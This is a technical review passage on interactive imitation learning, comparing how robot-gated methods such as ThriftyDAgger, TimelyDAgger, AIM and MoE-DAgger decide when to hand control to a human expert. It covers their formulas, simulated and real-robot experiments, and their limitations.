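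TubeDAgger was also less sensitive than LazyDAgger to the choice of limits, though the choice still mattered. On a double pendulum, LazyDAgger's score ranged from 268 to about 8,950 across five settings. TubeDAgger scored about 9,080 at three settings but 5,577 at a fourth, where the limits were 0.9 and 1. A larger problem is that the method must track how far the robot is through the task. If the robot pauses for a few seconds, the rule may compare its state with the wrong part of the tube. Lemmel and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, with trained policies as experts, so the tests did not include human delays or inconsistency.

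### Asking for approval of a planned action

A robot that is unsure doesn't always need to give up control. In ASkDAgger, which Luijkx, Ajanović and colleagues (2025), in *ASKDAGGER*, developed for robots with ready-made skills such as grasping, the robot first shows the expert what it plans to do. The plan might be a marked point on a camera image where it intends to pick up a bolt. The expert can respond in three ways:

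- If the expert approves the plan, the robot carries it out and adds it to the training data.
- If the expert rejects it, he or she marks the correct action, which the robot performs and learns from.
- If a rejected plan would have been right for a different command, the expert can also name that command. A plan to pick up a green bolt instead of a red one then becomes a correct example for "pick up the green bolt".

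Every answer here gives the learner at least one labelled action, unlike a plain yes or no. The answers also show how often the learner's plans are wrong at each level of uncertainty, and the system uses this to set its threshold. Suppose the user wants the expert to see 90% of faulty plans. The system fits a curve relating uncertainty to the chance of failure, uses it to estimate the outcomes of plans nobody checked, and chooses a threshold to meet that target. It also sends the expert a random share, r, of the plans below the threshold to get some answers about confident plans. If the threshold alone catches a share q of the faulty plans, the expert sees q + r(1 − q) of them in total. With r = 0.2, q needs to be 0.875 to reach 90%.

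In a test on handwritten digits with a target rate of 90%, the actual rate was 89.9%. It fell to 62.8% without the guessed outcomes, because most of the answers then came from cases where the model was already uncertain. In simulated pick-and-place tasks, ASkDAgger's learners matched or outperformed those of other methods with fewer expert demonstrations. On tasks with unfamiliar objects, relabelling rejected plans raised the average reward by 62%. Some of these objects had been distractors during training, so the learner had sometimes picked them up by mistake. Luijkx and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to put coloured bolts into a model engine, and most of the later training examples were approvals.

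In the engine task, an approval took the expert an average of 3.7 seconds and a demonstration took 7.0. The whole cycle of giving a command, planning, moving and resetting took about 37 seconds with an approval and 40 with a demonstration. Approval saves a larger share of the expert's time if the expert can do something else while the robot moves, but it does little to shorten the switching delay, which is also a problem for approval prompts in coding agents. The timings come from a single 45-minute recording, and the study did not measure mental effort.

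The method also requires the expert to recognise a bad plan before the robot carries it out. In the simulated tests, a program did this by running the plan, checking the result and resetting the scene, which a person can't do. The method suits occasional decisions better than continuous control, since a person couldn't approve 30 steering angles a second.

### When the signals are wrong

Disagreement and unfamiliarity are both imperfect signs of danger. In the ThriftyDAgger paper, Hoque and colleagues point out that a robot gripper moving through open space can differ a lot from the expert without causing harm. During a grasp, a small difference may make the robot drop the object. Even a classifier that predicted disagreement perfectly would have this problem, because the size of a difference doesn't show how much precision the task requires at that moment.

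A robot that requests help when variance across an ensemble crosses a threshold can miss moments when it needs help and ask when it doesn't. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives an example of each error from simulated driving. In one drive, the car in front suddenly turned right and the human expert saw a need to intervene, but the variance stayed below the threshold. In the other, the variance triggered a request on a curve that the learner could already handle. These are chosen examples, so they do not show how common such errors are.

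Cai and colleagues propose training a network to predict when the expert would intervene. The target is −1 for the expert's action, and +1 for the learner's action if it differs from the expert's by more than a set amount. Training also spreads high values back to earlier states, so the robot can ask for help before it makes a mistake. As the learner improves, fewer of its actions receive the +1 target, and it asks less often. This addresses the unnecessary requests on the curve, but the targets still depend on the size of the disagreement, so harmless differences can still receive +1.

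An ensemble can also agree on the wrong action because all its networks learned from the same demonstrations. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) studied a robot arm that had learned to wipe away a line with a straight stroke. The expert then switched to a zigzag motion. The line looked the same as before, so nothing in its appearance would make the networks disagree about the straight stroke.

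Their method, ConformalDAgger, adjusts the robot's uncertainty during the run. It places an interval around the learner's planned action and checks whether the expert's action falls inside whenever one is available. The width w then changes as follows:

w ← w + (η/p)(m − α).

Here m is 1 if the expert's action was outside the interval (a miss) and 0 if it was inside (a hit), α is the intended share of misses, η sets the step size, and p is the probability of seeing an expert action at that step. With α = 0.1, one miss widens the interval by as much as nine hits narrow it. The robot asks for help when the interval becomes too wide. After the switch to zigzags, it asked for more labels than EnsembleDAgger did and learned the new motion faster. Zhao and colleagues also let the expert step in occasionally without a request, so the expert can sometimes correct a robot that is confident but wrong.

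Better uncertainty estimates don't solve the problem of bottlenecks, where the robot must move precisely. A robot may have seen hundreds of demonstrations of moving a fork towards someone's mouth, so the state is familiar and its networks agree, but a small error could still hurt the person. ThriftyDAgger, which Hoque and colleagues later compared with these earlier rules, therefore also estimates the chance that the robot will fail from its current state.

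## ThriftyDAgger: asking when a state is new or risky, within a budget

ThriftyDAgger builds on LazyDAgger and requests a takeover when the robot reaches either a state unlike its training data or a familiar state from which it will probably fail. A limit on supervisor burden is hard to enforce directly, so Hoque and colleagues limit how often the robot asks for help. This has nearly the same effect when switching takes much longer than helping.

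### Measuring novelty and risk

Hoque and colleagues measure novelty much as EnsembleDAgger does, by the variance in the actions an ensemble proposes. They train five policy networks, each on its own random resample of the expert's data, and average the variance over the action's components, such as movement in three directions and a rotation.

Because this score can miss a familiar bottleneck, a separate network estimates Q(s, a), the chance that the learner will reach the goal if it takes action a in state s and then carries on without help. (In EIL, Q was a cost, so low values were good. Here, high values are good.) The exact definitions are

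Q(s_t, a_t) = E[G(s_t) + γG(s_{t+1}) + γ²G(s_{t+2}) + …]

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a),

where G(s) is 1 if s is a goal state and 0 otherwise. An episode ends when the robot reaches the goal, so at most one term in the sum is above zero. The discount γ makes a distant success count for slightly less than a near one. Hoque and colleagues set it to 0.9999, so a certain success 175 steps away, the longest episode in their main experiment, still counts as 0.98. Q is therefore almost the plain probability of success.

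The network learns Q from single recorded steps. For a step from state s to state s′, the loss is

½(Q(s, a) − y)²,

where y is 1 if s is a goal state and γQ(s′, π(s′)) if it is not, and π is the learner's policy. The goal state's target is 1, the state before it gets a target close to the goal state's estimate, and so on, so a success gradually raises the estimates along the path that led to it. The target uses the action that the learner would take in s′, even if the expert was in control at the time. An expert's smooth passage through a narrow gap therefore doesn't by itself make the gap look safe for the learner.

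Most recorded steps are nowhere near the goal, so Hoque and colleagues include a goal state in a tenth of each training batch. They also have the robot run ten episodes alone after every 2,000 steps of the main experiment, to keep the estimate current as the policy changes. As published, the loss has no explicit label for failure. It pulls the estimate for each state in a failed run towards a value 0.01% below that of the next state, which only weakly corrects an estimate that starts too high. But Hoque and colleagues argue that the estimate doesn't have to be very accurate, because it only needs to separate clearly risky states from the rest, which is easier than choosing the best action in each one. In their main experiment, it flagged a ring that was stuck against the side of a cylinder.

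### Taking over and giving control back

While the robot is in control, it requests a takeover if

Novelty(s) > δ_h or Risk(s, π(s)) > β_h.

Hoque and colleagues show an example of each on the project's website. In one early episode, the robot missed its grasp and reached a state new enough to trigger a takeover. In another, the ring started in an awkward position that the learner could not yet handle, and the risk estimate triggered the takeover.

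The robot gets control back only if

‖π(s) − a\*‖² < δ_r and Risk(s, π(s)) < β_r,

where a\* is the expert's action. Suppose δ_r is 0.05 and β_r is 0.2. If the learner's action is within 0.01 of the expert's but the risk is 0.5, the expert stays in control. The expert also stays in control if the risk is 0.1 but the difference is 0.3. As in LazyDAgger, the return test is the stricter one, so β_r is lower than β_h.

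Both rules are designed to avoid relying on the risk estimate in unfamiliar states, where the network has no data and its output could be arbitrarily high or low. In the takeover rule, a novel state triggers a request whatever the risk estimate is, so the estimate matters only in familiar states. The return rule uses the difference between the learner's and expert's actions for the same purpose. If the learner would do nearly what the expert is doing, the state is probably familiar and the risk estimate more reliable.

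The risk estimate also improves on LazyDAgger's return test by taking later steps into account. LazyDAgger's test checks only whether the learner and the expert agree on the current action, but a learner can agree with the expert on how to approach the cylinder and still fail to thread the ring 20 steps later.

### Setting four thresholds with one number

LazyDAgger needed careful tuning, and its users could not easily predict how many requests they would get. Adding a second test for each switch might seem to make this worse, as Brown, in *Behavioral Cloning and Interactive Imitation Learning*, a set of lecture slides by one of ThriftyDAgger's developers, acknowledges. ThriftyDAgger's solution is to have the user choose a single number, the intervention budget α, which is the share of time steps at which the robot may request a takeover. The computer then sets all four thresholds from past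 data and updates them after each episode:

- The takeover thresholds δ_h and β_h are the (1 − α) quantiles of the novelty and risk scores in states the learner has visited.
- The return threshold β_r is the median of those risk scores.
- The return threshold δ_r is the average squared difference between the learner's and the expert's actions in states the expert has visited.

For example, if the learner has visited 5,000 states and α is 0.01, ThriftyDAgger sorts their risk scores and sets β_h so that only the top 50 exceed it. It sets the novelty threshold the same way. If new states resemble the old ones, each test should trigger about one request in a 100-step episode. If the two tests flag different states, the combined request rate can reach 2α.

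With thresholds of this kind, only the ranking of the risk scores matters. If the network overstated every risk but kept the states in the right order, the thresholds would rise too, and the robot would make the same requests. The rule therefore tolerates a badly calibrated estimate, but the user never chooses how much risk is acceptable.

### Threading a ring in simulation

In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Each interactive method started with the same 30 demonstrations (2,687 steps) and then trained for 10,000 steps, with at most 175 per episode. ThriftyDAgger's budget was α = 0.01. The expert steered with a keyboard, and the simulation paused until a key was pressed, so a slow reaction couldn't do any damage. Behaviour cloning received 15 extra demonstrations to make up for having no takeovers.

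The table shows how often each trained learner succeeded, first alone and then with an expert available, and how much help each method used during training. The per-episode figures cover only successful episodes. The last column covers all training episodes but excludes the original 30 demonstrations.

| | Successes alone, out of 100 | Successes with help, out of 20 | Takeovers per episode | Expert actions per episode | Expert actions in total |
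|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24 | – | – | – | 1,317 |
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 17 | 3.89 | 19.8 | 1,540 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 11 | 1.46 | 13.2 | 996 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 20 | 1.49 | 20.3 | 1,705 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 | 12 | 0.79 | 35.1 | 2,555 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 | 18 | 0.99 | 7.8 | 936 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 20 | 0.88 | 43.6 | 4,153 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best learner, beating even HG-DAgger, the expert-gated method. Hoque and colleagues conclude that their rule finds moments at least as informative as those a knowledgeable person would choose. With 100 trials per learner, the 95% confidence interval for the 16-point lead runs from about 3 to 29 points. That interval doesn't account for variation between training runs, and the step counts imply that each method was trained only once.

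A bigger problem is that the learners had unequal amounts of data. ThriftyDAgger's expert performed 4,153 actions during training, about 2.4 times as many as HG-DAgger's. A fairer test would have let HG-DAgger continue until its expert had performed as many. More data can't fully explain ThriftyDAgger's success, because ThriftyDAgger without novelty also used more expert actions than HG-DAgger and succeeded in only 49 trials. But the experiment doesn't show that ThriftyDAgger chose better moments for the expert to intervene than the human expert did.

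A second simulated task, stacking one block on another, gives further reason for caution. ThriftyDAgger's learner succeeded in 52 of 100 trials and HG-DAgger's in 56, although HG-DAgger's expert had performed about a third fewer actions during training. ThriftyDAgger still did better than the other learner-gated methods, LazyDAgger (40) and SafeDAgger (3), and better than versions of itself without the risk criterion (31) or the novelty criterion (8).

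Both signals therefore seem to matter, but the ablations (the versions with one signal removed) don't show exactly why. In the ring task, an average takeover lasted about 11 actions without the risk signal and about 49 with it, because the robot had to wait until its risk fell below the median. The full method may have done better because it asked at better moments, or because the expert demonstrated much longer stretches of the task. A version that used risk only to start takeovers, or only to end them, would help separate these explanations.

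The version without novelty is easier to interpret. With an expert available after training, it made only 0.33 requests per successful episode and completed 12 of 20 trials. We would expect this if the risk estimate is unreliable in unfamiliar states, since nothing else in that version could trigger a takeover there.

The budget α limits how often the expert takes over, but not how long each takeover lasts. In the experiment, α was set to 1%, and Hoque and colleagues report that 1.15% of steps triggered a novelty switch and 0.79% a risk switch, both close to the target. The expert was nevertheless in control for 42% of the training steps.

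### When fewer, longer takeovers cost less

Whether ThriftyDAgger reduces the expert's burden depends on the switching delay, L. In the formula B = C(L + I), C × I is the number of expert actions per episode, so the table gives these burdens:

- ThriftyDAgger: 0.88L + 43.6
- SafeDAgger: 3.89L + 19.8
- LazyDAgger: 1.46L + 13.2

ThriftyDAgger and SafeDAgger have the same burden when 3.01L = 23.8, or when L is about 8 time steps. ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger have the same burden when 0.58L = 30.4, or when L is about 52 time steps. In each comparison, ThriftyDAgger has the lower burden only if the delay is longer than this break-even value. At one action per second, the speed of the cable experiment described below, the break-even delays would be about 8 and 52 seconds. An expert who is already at the controls might switch in under 8 seconds. Someone who has to stop writing a report and work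 out what a robot is doing could easily take longer than 8 seconds, but perhaps not 52.

These figures leave out failed episodes, which also took the expert's time. Over the whole training run, ThriftyDAgger made 84 requests to LazyDAgger's 82 and used about four times as many expert actions, so its burden was higher at any delay. But the robot and expert together completed the task 76 times under ThriftyDAgger and only 37 times under LazyDAgger. The next table compares the break-even delays under all three ways of counting.

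| ThriftyDAgger compared with | Successful episodes only | Whole training run | Whole run, per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| LazyDAgger | 52 | never cheaper | 25 |
| HG-DAgger | 38 | 61 | 88 |

The last column seems most useful if the robot is doing real work while it learns. If the only aim is to train a good learner, successes during training matter less than the quality of the finished policy, and ThriftyDAgger's extra burden produced a learner that succeeded in 73 trials instead of 48.

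The HG-DAgger row counts only the expert's actions and switches, but the expert also had to watch the robot for the other 8,295 steps. If those steps are counted, ThriftyDAgger has the lower burden at any delay. The comparison with SafeDAgger depends heavily on SafeDAgger's threshold, which marked about 20% of states as unsafe. A looser threshold would have led to fewer requests and might have changed the result in either direction. Hoque and colleagues also tested the methods with ten people who each supervised three simulated robots, a setting closer to the one ThriftyDAgger was designed for.

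### Routing a cable with a surgical robot

In the physical experiment, a da Vinci surgical robot had to lay a red cable in a figure of eight around four pegs. The learner saw only small camera images and moved the gripper up to a centimetre at a time. Hoque and colleagues recorded 25 demonstrations, then trained ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger for 1,500 steps each, again with α = 0.01. The expert steered the robot through its usual hand controls.

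ThriftyDAgger's learner succeeded in 12 of 15 trials without help and HG-DAgger's in 10, while a policy cloned from the 25 demonstrations never succeeded. The two extra successes could easily be due to chance. ThriftyDAgger used 27 takeovers and 347 expert actions, and HG-DAgger used 31 and 301, so the amounts of help were much closer than in the ring experiment. The test is good evidence that the rule works with camera images on a real robot and can roughly match a person who watches constantly. Hoque and colleagues didn't include the other learner-gated methods, so we can't tell from this test whether ThriftyDAgger is better than they are.

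With an expert available after training, both methods succeeded in all 15 trials. The expert took over six times under each method, taking a total of 23 actions under ThriftyDAgger and 41 under HG-DAgger. In one trial shown on the project's website, the robot asked for help when the cable began to push against itself, then continued alone once the expert had untangled it. In a trial without help, the robot stalled at the second peg, got free, and passed all four pegs, but ran out of time before reaching the final position.

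### A goal test, shared controls and experience of failure

ThriftyDAgger needs a test for whether the robot has reached its goal. Such a test is easy to write for putting a ring on a cylinder but harder for a task such as tidying a room, where people may disagree about when the job is done. The risk estimate also doesn't cover anything the goal test leaves out, so a robot that always threads the ring but scratches the table on the way would have an estimated risk close to zero.

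The robot also has to fail, or at least come close, for the risk estimate to be useful. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, point out that collecting failures may be undesirable or impossible where safety is critical. In the ring task, a failed attempt only wasted time. In the cable task, software kept the gripper at least a centimetre from the centre of each peg, so the robot could explore without hitting them. A self-driving car couldn't learn its risk of a crash this way on public roads.

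The return rule compares the expert's and the learner's actions at each step, so both must use the same controls. If an expert moved the ring by hand, there would be no control input to compare with the learner's. Turning the gripper left or right may work equally well, but the squared difference between the two actions is large, so the expert could remain in control for longer than necessary. The instructions that Hoque and colleagues published with their code ask users to break such ties the same way every time, since the policy gives only one action for each state, and list the ten steps their own expert followed. A less consistent expert could both confuse the learner and delay the return.

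### Requests the robot doesn't need

A budget based on quantiles produces requests whether or not the learner needs help. Suppose the risk estimates are accurate and α is 0.01. If a poor learner's past states had risks between 60% and 95%, the threshold might be 94%, and the robot would carry on alone with a 90% chance of failure. If a good learner's past states had risks between 0 and 3%, it might ask for help at 3%. The second case wastes the expert's time, but the first is worse, because a user who set a low budget might take few requests to mean that the robot was doing well.

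Cai and colleagues object that a rate chosen by hand doesn't fall as the learner improves. On a simulated straight road with traffic cones and one roadblock, they found that ThriftyDAgger still asked for help along the whole row of obstacles after 2,000 training steps. Their method asked only when the car was close to the cones or the roadblock. However, their method also sets its takeover threshold as a quantile of past scores, so part of the objection applies to it too.

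Li and colleagues found the same problem when they tested ThriftyDAgger's gate on real robots with a large pretrained policy. The gate often triggered requests for help during runs that were going well, especially early in training. In one task, taking a towel and a screwdriver out of a basket, the robot succeeded by itself in 15 of 20 runs. The published score for the robot and expert together implies that ThriftyDAgger's gate fired in 18 of the 20 runs, so at least 13 of the 15 successful runs included an unnecessary request. By the same calculation, Li and colleagues' own gate fired in 14 runs, which is fewer but still more than half. During training, they left the expert in control for the rest of each run after a handover, so they did not test ThriftyDAgger's return rule.

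The original ring experiment also suggests that many requests were unnecessary. The finished learner could complete 73% of trials alone, so it would have failed in about five of the 20 trials with an expert available, but it made 27 requests. This comparison may overstate the excess, because some trials could have needed more than one takeover and a request can be sensible even if the robot would have succeeded by luck.

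Several later papers report better results than ThriftyDAgger or similar gates. *TimelyDAgger* (2026), for example, had the highest success after training in 13 of 15 settings. A simpler improvement might be to change α over time. Hoque and colleagues suggest a higher budget during training than afterwards, and a lower one at night, when fewer people are available to help. But they tested only α = 0.01 in the ring and cable experiments, and *Scalable Lifelong Imitation Learning for Robot Fleets* (Hoque, 2024) still leaves the effect of other budgets to future work. Users therefore have to test a smaller budget themselves to learn how much it would reduce performance.

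## Robot experiments on the timing of takeovers

A gate can correctly predict that a run will fail and still hand over control at a poor moment. Suppose a robot can open a drawer but can't grasp the object inside because it lies at an unfamiliar angle. If the expert takes over at the start, much of the recording shows how to open the drawer, which the robot can already do. If the expert waits until the robot has knocked the object over, the recording shows how to recover and may leave out the ordinary grasp. Both takeovers rescue the run, and a test of failure prediction gives them the same score.

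*TimelyDAgger* treats which runs the expert should take over and when to take over as separate problems. In one simulated test, the expert took over a drawer task at one of six fixed steps. Each dataset contained the same number of expert actions, and the training was identical. The trained policy succeeded in 42% of runs when the expert took over immediately and in 78% when the expert waited until step 80. The test used no failure detector, so the difference came from timing alone.

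### Good detectors with poor timing

Waiting too long can also make the rescue fail. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, studied this in simulated driving, with a program as the expert. Their gate forecasts traffic over the next second or two. It leaves the learner in control while emergency braking would still prevent a collision, and triggers a takeover once braking is no longer enough but another manoeuvre, such as swerving, would work. They replayed the learner's drives and noted when this gate and three simpler ones would first have triggered a takeover. The table covers 276 stretches of driving that ended in a collision and 699 that did not.

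| Gate fires when | First alarm in the last 2 seconds | First alarm earlier | No alarm before collision | Alarm without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner and expert steer differently | 39 | 235 | 2 | 618 |
| Learner slows down too little | 14 | 259 | 3 | 660 |
| Constant speeds would cause a collision | 138 | 133 | 5 | 416 |
| Braking is not enough but another manoeuvre is | 180 | 40 | 56 | 204 |

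The steering gate missed only two collisions, but it usually fired long before the expert was needed. Zhong and colleagues' gate missed many more, but its alarms came at more useful times. The two-second window favours a gate designed to wait, so their test with real takeovers is more convincing. When they delayed the takeover by 0.3 seconds, the rate of collisions with the road user that had triggered the alarm rose from 11.1% to 28.0%. Taking over earlier brought no clear improvement. Without the data collected using this gate, the final policy's success rate fell from 73.3% to 65.6%.

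A monitor can also get a high detection score just by tracking elapsed time. Failed runs often continue until a time limit while successful ones stop early, so a score that rises with each step can separate the two. *EgoOddball* (2026) examines this problem and cites a case from *RESCUE* (2026) in which counting the robot's action sequences distinguished failures from successes perfectly. *RESCUE* instead evaluates alarms by whether acting on them lowers the expected cost of completing the task.

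### How TimelyDAgger chooses the moment

TimelyDAgger works with vision-language-action models. One part of such a model processes the camera images and the instruction, and passes a long list of numbers, z, to a second part that generates the movements. TimelyDAgger monitors z rather than the images or the movements, because an unusual image may appear well before the robot needs help, and unusual movements may appear only after a mistake.

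Before the robot starts work, a computer collects the values of z for the original demonstrations and finds the few directions in which they vary most. These directions form a subspace. The score for a new observation is its distance from that subspace:

s = ‖(I − P)(z − μ)‖.

Here μ is the average of z over the demonstrations, I is the identity matrix, and P projects a vector onto the subspace. The score is zero if the usual kinds of variation fully account for z, and it grows as z departs from them.

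The computer sets the threshold, γ, using a separate set of successful runs. It takes the highest score in each run and chooses γ so that only a fraction α of these scores exceed it. With 100 runs and α = 0.05, about five successful runs would have triggered an unnecessary request. ThriftyDAgger, by contrast, ranks the learner's own past states, so some of them always count as risky or new. Under TimelyDAgger's initial threshold, a learner whose runs all resembled successful ones would rarely ask for help.

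After a takeover the expert completes the episode, so there is no return rule. During the first few expert actions, the computer also records what the robot would have done, and uses the comparison to adjust the threshold for later episodes:

γ ← γ exp(−βy).

- If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the request probably came too late. Then y = 1 and the threshold falls.
- If the expert does not undo it, and the robot would have acted much like the expert throughout, the request probably came too early. Then y = −1 and the threshold rises.
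- Otherwise y = 0 and the threshold stays the same.

With a step size β of 0.1, for example, one late request lowers the threshold by about 10% and one early request raises it by about 11%. *TimelyDAgger* compared this adjustment with a fixed threshold on two tasks in simulation, and the adjustment produced a better final policy on both.

The rule learns only from episodes with a takeover, so if the threshold is so high that the robot fails without asking for help, the rule cannot lower it. Agreement is also an imperfect sign that the robot asked too early, because the robot and the expert may approach an object in the same way and differ only when they grasp it.

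### Results with equal numbers of expert actions

The main experiment used 15 combinations of 11 simulated tasks and three vision-language-action models. Each model first learned a task under narrow conditions, then had to handle a new position, angle or object. A program acted as the expert. All methods used the same training settings and could keep the same number of expert actions for training.

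The experiments compared TimelyDAgger with complete demonstrations, Diff-DAgger, and a rule that handed over control after a failure, which stood in for a human who watches and intervenes. The table gives success rates after training, in percent, for five of the 15 combinations and the average over all 15. The detection score is for TimelyDAgger only, and it is 100 if every failed run scores above every successful one.

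| Task and model | Detection score | TimelyDAgger | Diff-DAgger | Takeover after failure | Complete demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack green cube, π0.5 | 99.7 | 81 | 34 | 29 | 49 |
| Build green pyramid, π0.5 | 97.4 | 53 | 46 | 47 | 50 |
| PickPlane, π0.5 | 96.4 | 81 | 84 | 63 | 0 |
| Stack green cube, X-VLA | 100.0 | 67 | 64 | 76 | 58 |
| PickPlane, X-VLA | 61.3 | 84 | 58 | 35 | 72 |
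| Average of all 15 | 94.4 | 70 | 52 | 47 | 49 |

TimelyDAgger has a large average lead, but it beat complete demonstrations by only three points on the green pyramid. The table includes two combinations in which it came second. When X-VLA stacked cubes, TimelyDAgger's detection was perfect, but the rule of waiting for a failure produced a better policy. On PickPlane with the same model, TimelyDAgger had its worst detection score and its best success rate. A gate's detection score is therefore a poor predictor of how much the learner gains from its requests.

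*TimelyDAgger* proposes a more direct measure, the share of expert actions that show the part of the task the robot needs to learn. For stacking the green cube with π0.5, this share was 88% under TimelyDAgger and between 22% and 49% under the other methods. Methods with a higher share usually produced better policies, with an average rank correlation of 0.72, but each correlation is based on only four methods. Someone must also mark the relevant part of the task by hand. The measure doesn't explain the cube-stacking loss with X-VLA, where TimelyDAgger, the failure rule and complete demonstrations all had a share of about 54%.

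The gate could probably still improve. On what appears to be the drawer task from the fixed-step test, TimelyDAgger reached 66%, compared with 78% for a takeover at step 80. A fixed step works only if the difficult part always comes at about the same time, but the gap shows that better timing was possible. The experiment didn't include ThriftyDAgger.

In the real-robot task, the robot had to pick up a cable, pass it from one gripper to the other and insert it into a board. The experimenters moved the board to two new positions, so the robot mainly needed help with the insertion. With the same number of expert actions, TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate at both positions, followed by human-gated takeovers and then complete demonstrations. These results come from "selected sequences" of 30 consecutive trials per method, and the selection could have inflated any method's success rate.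 Human-gated takeovers beat complete demonstrations here, but in simulation the rule that waits for failure did slightly worse than complete demonstrations. That rule may be a poor stand-in for a person who can see trouble coming.

### Learning the expert's own intervention rule

A robot can also learn from the expert when to ask for help. Cai and colleagues' method, AIM, first lets the expert supervise one or two runs and step in at will. It then trains the network described earlier, which gives high values to actions that differ from the expert's. The robot requests a takeover when the value of its action is in the top 5% of past values, and regains control when its action is close enough to the expert's.

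Cai and colleagues compared AIM with other methods in a driving simulator and a grid world, allowing up to 2,000 steps of expert involvement. Trained neural policies acted as the experts. In driving, AIM's learner succeeded in 82% of test runs, almost as often as the expert (84%). ThriftyDAgger reached 58%, EnsembleDAgger 60% and HG-DAgger 61%. In the grid world, AIM reached 63% with about 400 expert steps, while ThriftyDAgger reached 42% with the full 2,000. Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency. AIM's success rate in driving was 24 percentage points higher than ThriftyDAgger's, or 41% higher in relative terms.

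AIM's advantage in driving seems to depend on spreading high values back to earlier states. Without that step, success fell from 82% to 57%, about the same as ThriftyDAgger. This is probably because AIM's direct training targets come from states where the expert already has control, while the gate has to recognise the states before the expert takes over.

A small real-robot experiment supports this explanation. In *When, Where, and What to Correct*, Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026) trained one gate on the moments when a person was correcting the robot and another on the five steps before each correction. On ten new runs without a person, the first gate never fired and the second fired in all ten. But in one task the second gate anticipated only 17 of 36 corrections that it had not seen in training, and Singh and colleagues warn that different people may step in at different moments.

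AIM's results provide little evidence about such differences. Its simulated expert intervened whenever its action differed enough from the learner's, the same test AIM uses to define its targets. A real supervisor might ignore a large but harmless difference or react late to a small but dangerous one. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test AIM with real people.

### Telling normal variation from trouble

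A gate based on disagreement can also go wrong when a task has several good solutions. If some demonstrations go clockwise around an obstacle and others go anticlockwise, the policies in an ensemble may disagree at the fork even though each plan would work. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) avoids the ensemble by using the training loss of a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. In training, the computer adds noise to an expert's actions, and the loss measures how badly the network predicts what is needed to recover them. During a run, Diff-DAgger computes the same loss for the actions the robot plans. Either route around the obstacle should give a low loss, because the demonstrations contain both.

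The robot asks for help if the loss exceeds a high quantile of the training losses, usually the 99th percentile, for K checks in a row. Setting K to 2 filters out brief spikes but delays the request by one check.

Lee and colleagues compared when three methods request help, using 100 runs per task. When the robot had learned to push a block from two experts who rotated it in opposite directions, Diff-DAgger triggered a request for help in all the failed runs, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 29% for an ensemble. It also triggered one in 48% of the successful runs, more often than either of the others. With only one expert, the two older methods triggered requests too often. They did so in almost every run, including 98% of the successful runs for ThriftyDAgger and 89% for the ensemble.

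These figures count a request at any point in a run, so they don't measure timing. A single example gives some idea of timing. Diff-DAgger requested help after 9.1 seconds, when a charger began to slip from the gripper. In its own run, ThriftyDAgger requested help after 14.7 seconds, when the robot had already dropped the charger, and the ensemble never requested help. With equal numbers of expert demonstrations, Diff-DAgger's policy plugged in the charger from camera images in 84% of runs, compared with 47% for ThriftyDAgger's policy and 49% for a policy trained on complete demonstrations.

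However, the same number of demonstrations can take different amounts of effort. The expert finishes each run after a takeover, so a gate that triggers takeovers early collects more expert actions per demonstration. When *TimelyDAgger* equalised the number of expert actions instead, Diff-DAgger's average was only three points above that of complete demonstrations. The tasks and models also differed, so the method of counting may explain only part of the change.

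Heo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MoE-DAgger*, address normal transitions between the stages of a task. Their policy has five action generators, one each for approaching, aligning, pushing, withdrawing and returning. A network called a router gives the generators weights p₁ to p₅, which add up to 1, and the robot performs the weighted average of their actions. The router's uncertainty is its normalised entropy,

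H = −(1/log 5) Σ pₖ log pₖ,

which is 0 if one generator has all the weight and 1 if the weight is evenly spread. Entropy doesn't depend on which generators share the weight. If the first two have 0.475 each and the rest share what is left, H is 0.57. It is also 0.57 if the first and last have 0.475 each. The robot may be moving normally from approaching to aligning in the first case, but in the second it can't tell whether it is starting or finishing.

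MoE-DAgger triggers a request for help if entropy stays high, except during a transition between neighbouring stages that lasts no more than 1.5 seconds. It also triggers one if such a transition takes too long or the router repeatedly selects an earlier stage. Heo and colleagues replayed 100 recorded runs and had each method select 30. MoE-DAgger's first request came during the critical part of a failing run in 25 cases, compared with 21 for disagreement between overlapping action plans, 19 for an ensemble and 1 for entropy alone, which tended to trigger requests as the robot finished its approach. However, MoE-DAgger requires extra preparation, because someone must divide the task into ordered stages and label them in the demonstrations.

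### Gates compared with people's own timing

Heo and colleagues also compared their gate with a person's judgement. An operator who couldn't see the gate's scores took over whenever the robot seemed likely to fail, become unsafe or handle the object badly. Each method collected about 113 seconds of human control for pushing a cube on a lower shelf and about 128 seconds for pushing one on an upper shelf. The trained policies then made 50 attempts per task.

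| | Lower shelf | Upper shelf |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data | 52% | 48% |
| Additional complete demonstrations | 58% | 46% |
| Entropy alone | 62% | 52% |
| Takeover chosen by a person | 72% | 68% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 84% | 68% |
| Disagreement between action plans | 82% | 72% |
| MoE-DAgger | 84% | 78% |

MoE-DAgger outperformed the person by 12 points on one task and 10 on the other. With 50 attempts each, the 95% intervals run from about −4 to 28 and from −7 to 27, so the lead could be due to chance. Its gain over entropy alone is clearer. The simpler disagreement gates performed almost as well, so knowledge of the stages may help mainly when a gate uses entropy.

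Tang and Zhi (2026), in *AutoIntervene*, found a similar advantage for automatic timing on seven tasks with a two-armed robot. Their gate compares the camera images and the robot's planned actions with similar moments in successful runs. After two rounds of training, policies trained with automatic switching succeeded in 80.0% of runs, compared with 68.6% for manual switching, although the operator had controlled the robot for less time (123 seconds per task against 180). Manual switching did slightly better on two of the seven tasks. Tang and Zhi attribute part of the gain to the timing of the robot's return to control, because a person may keep control after the robot has recovered, which adds data on things it already does well.

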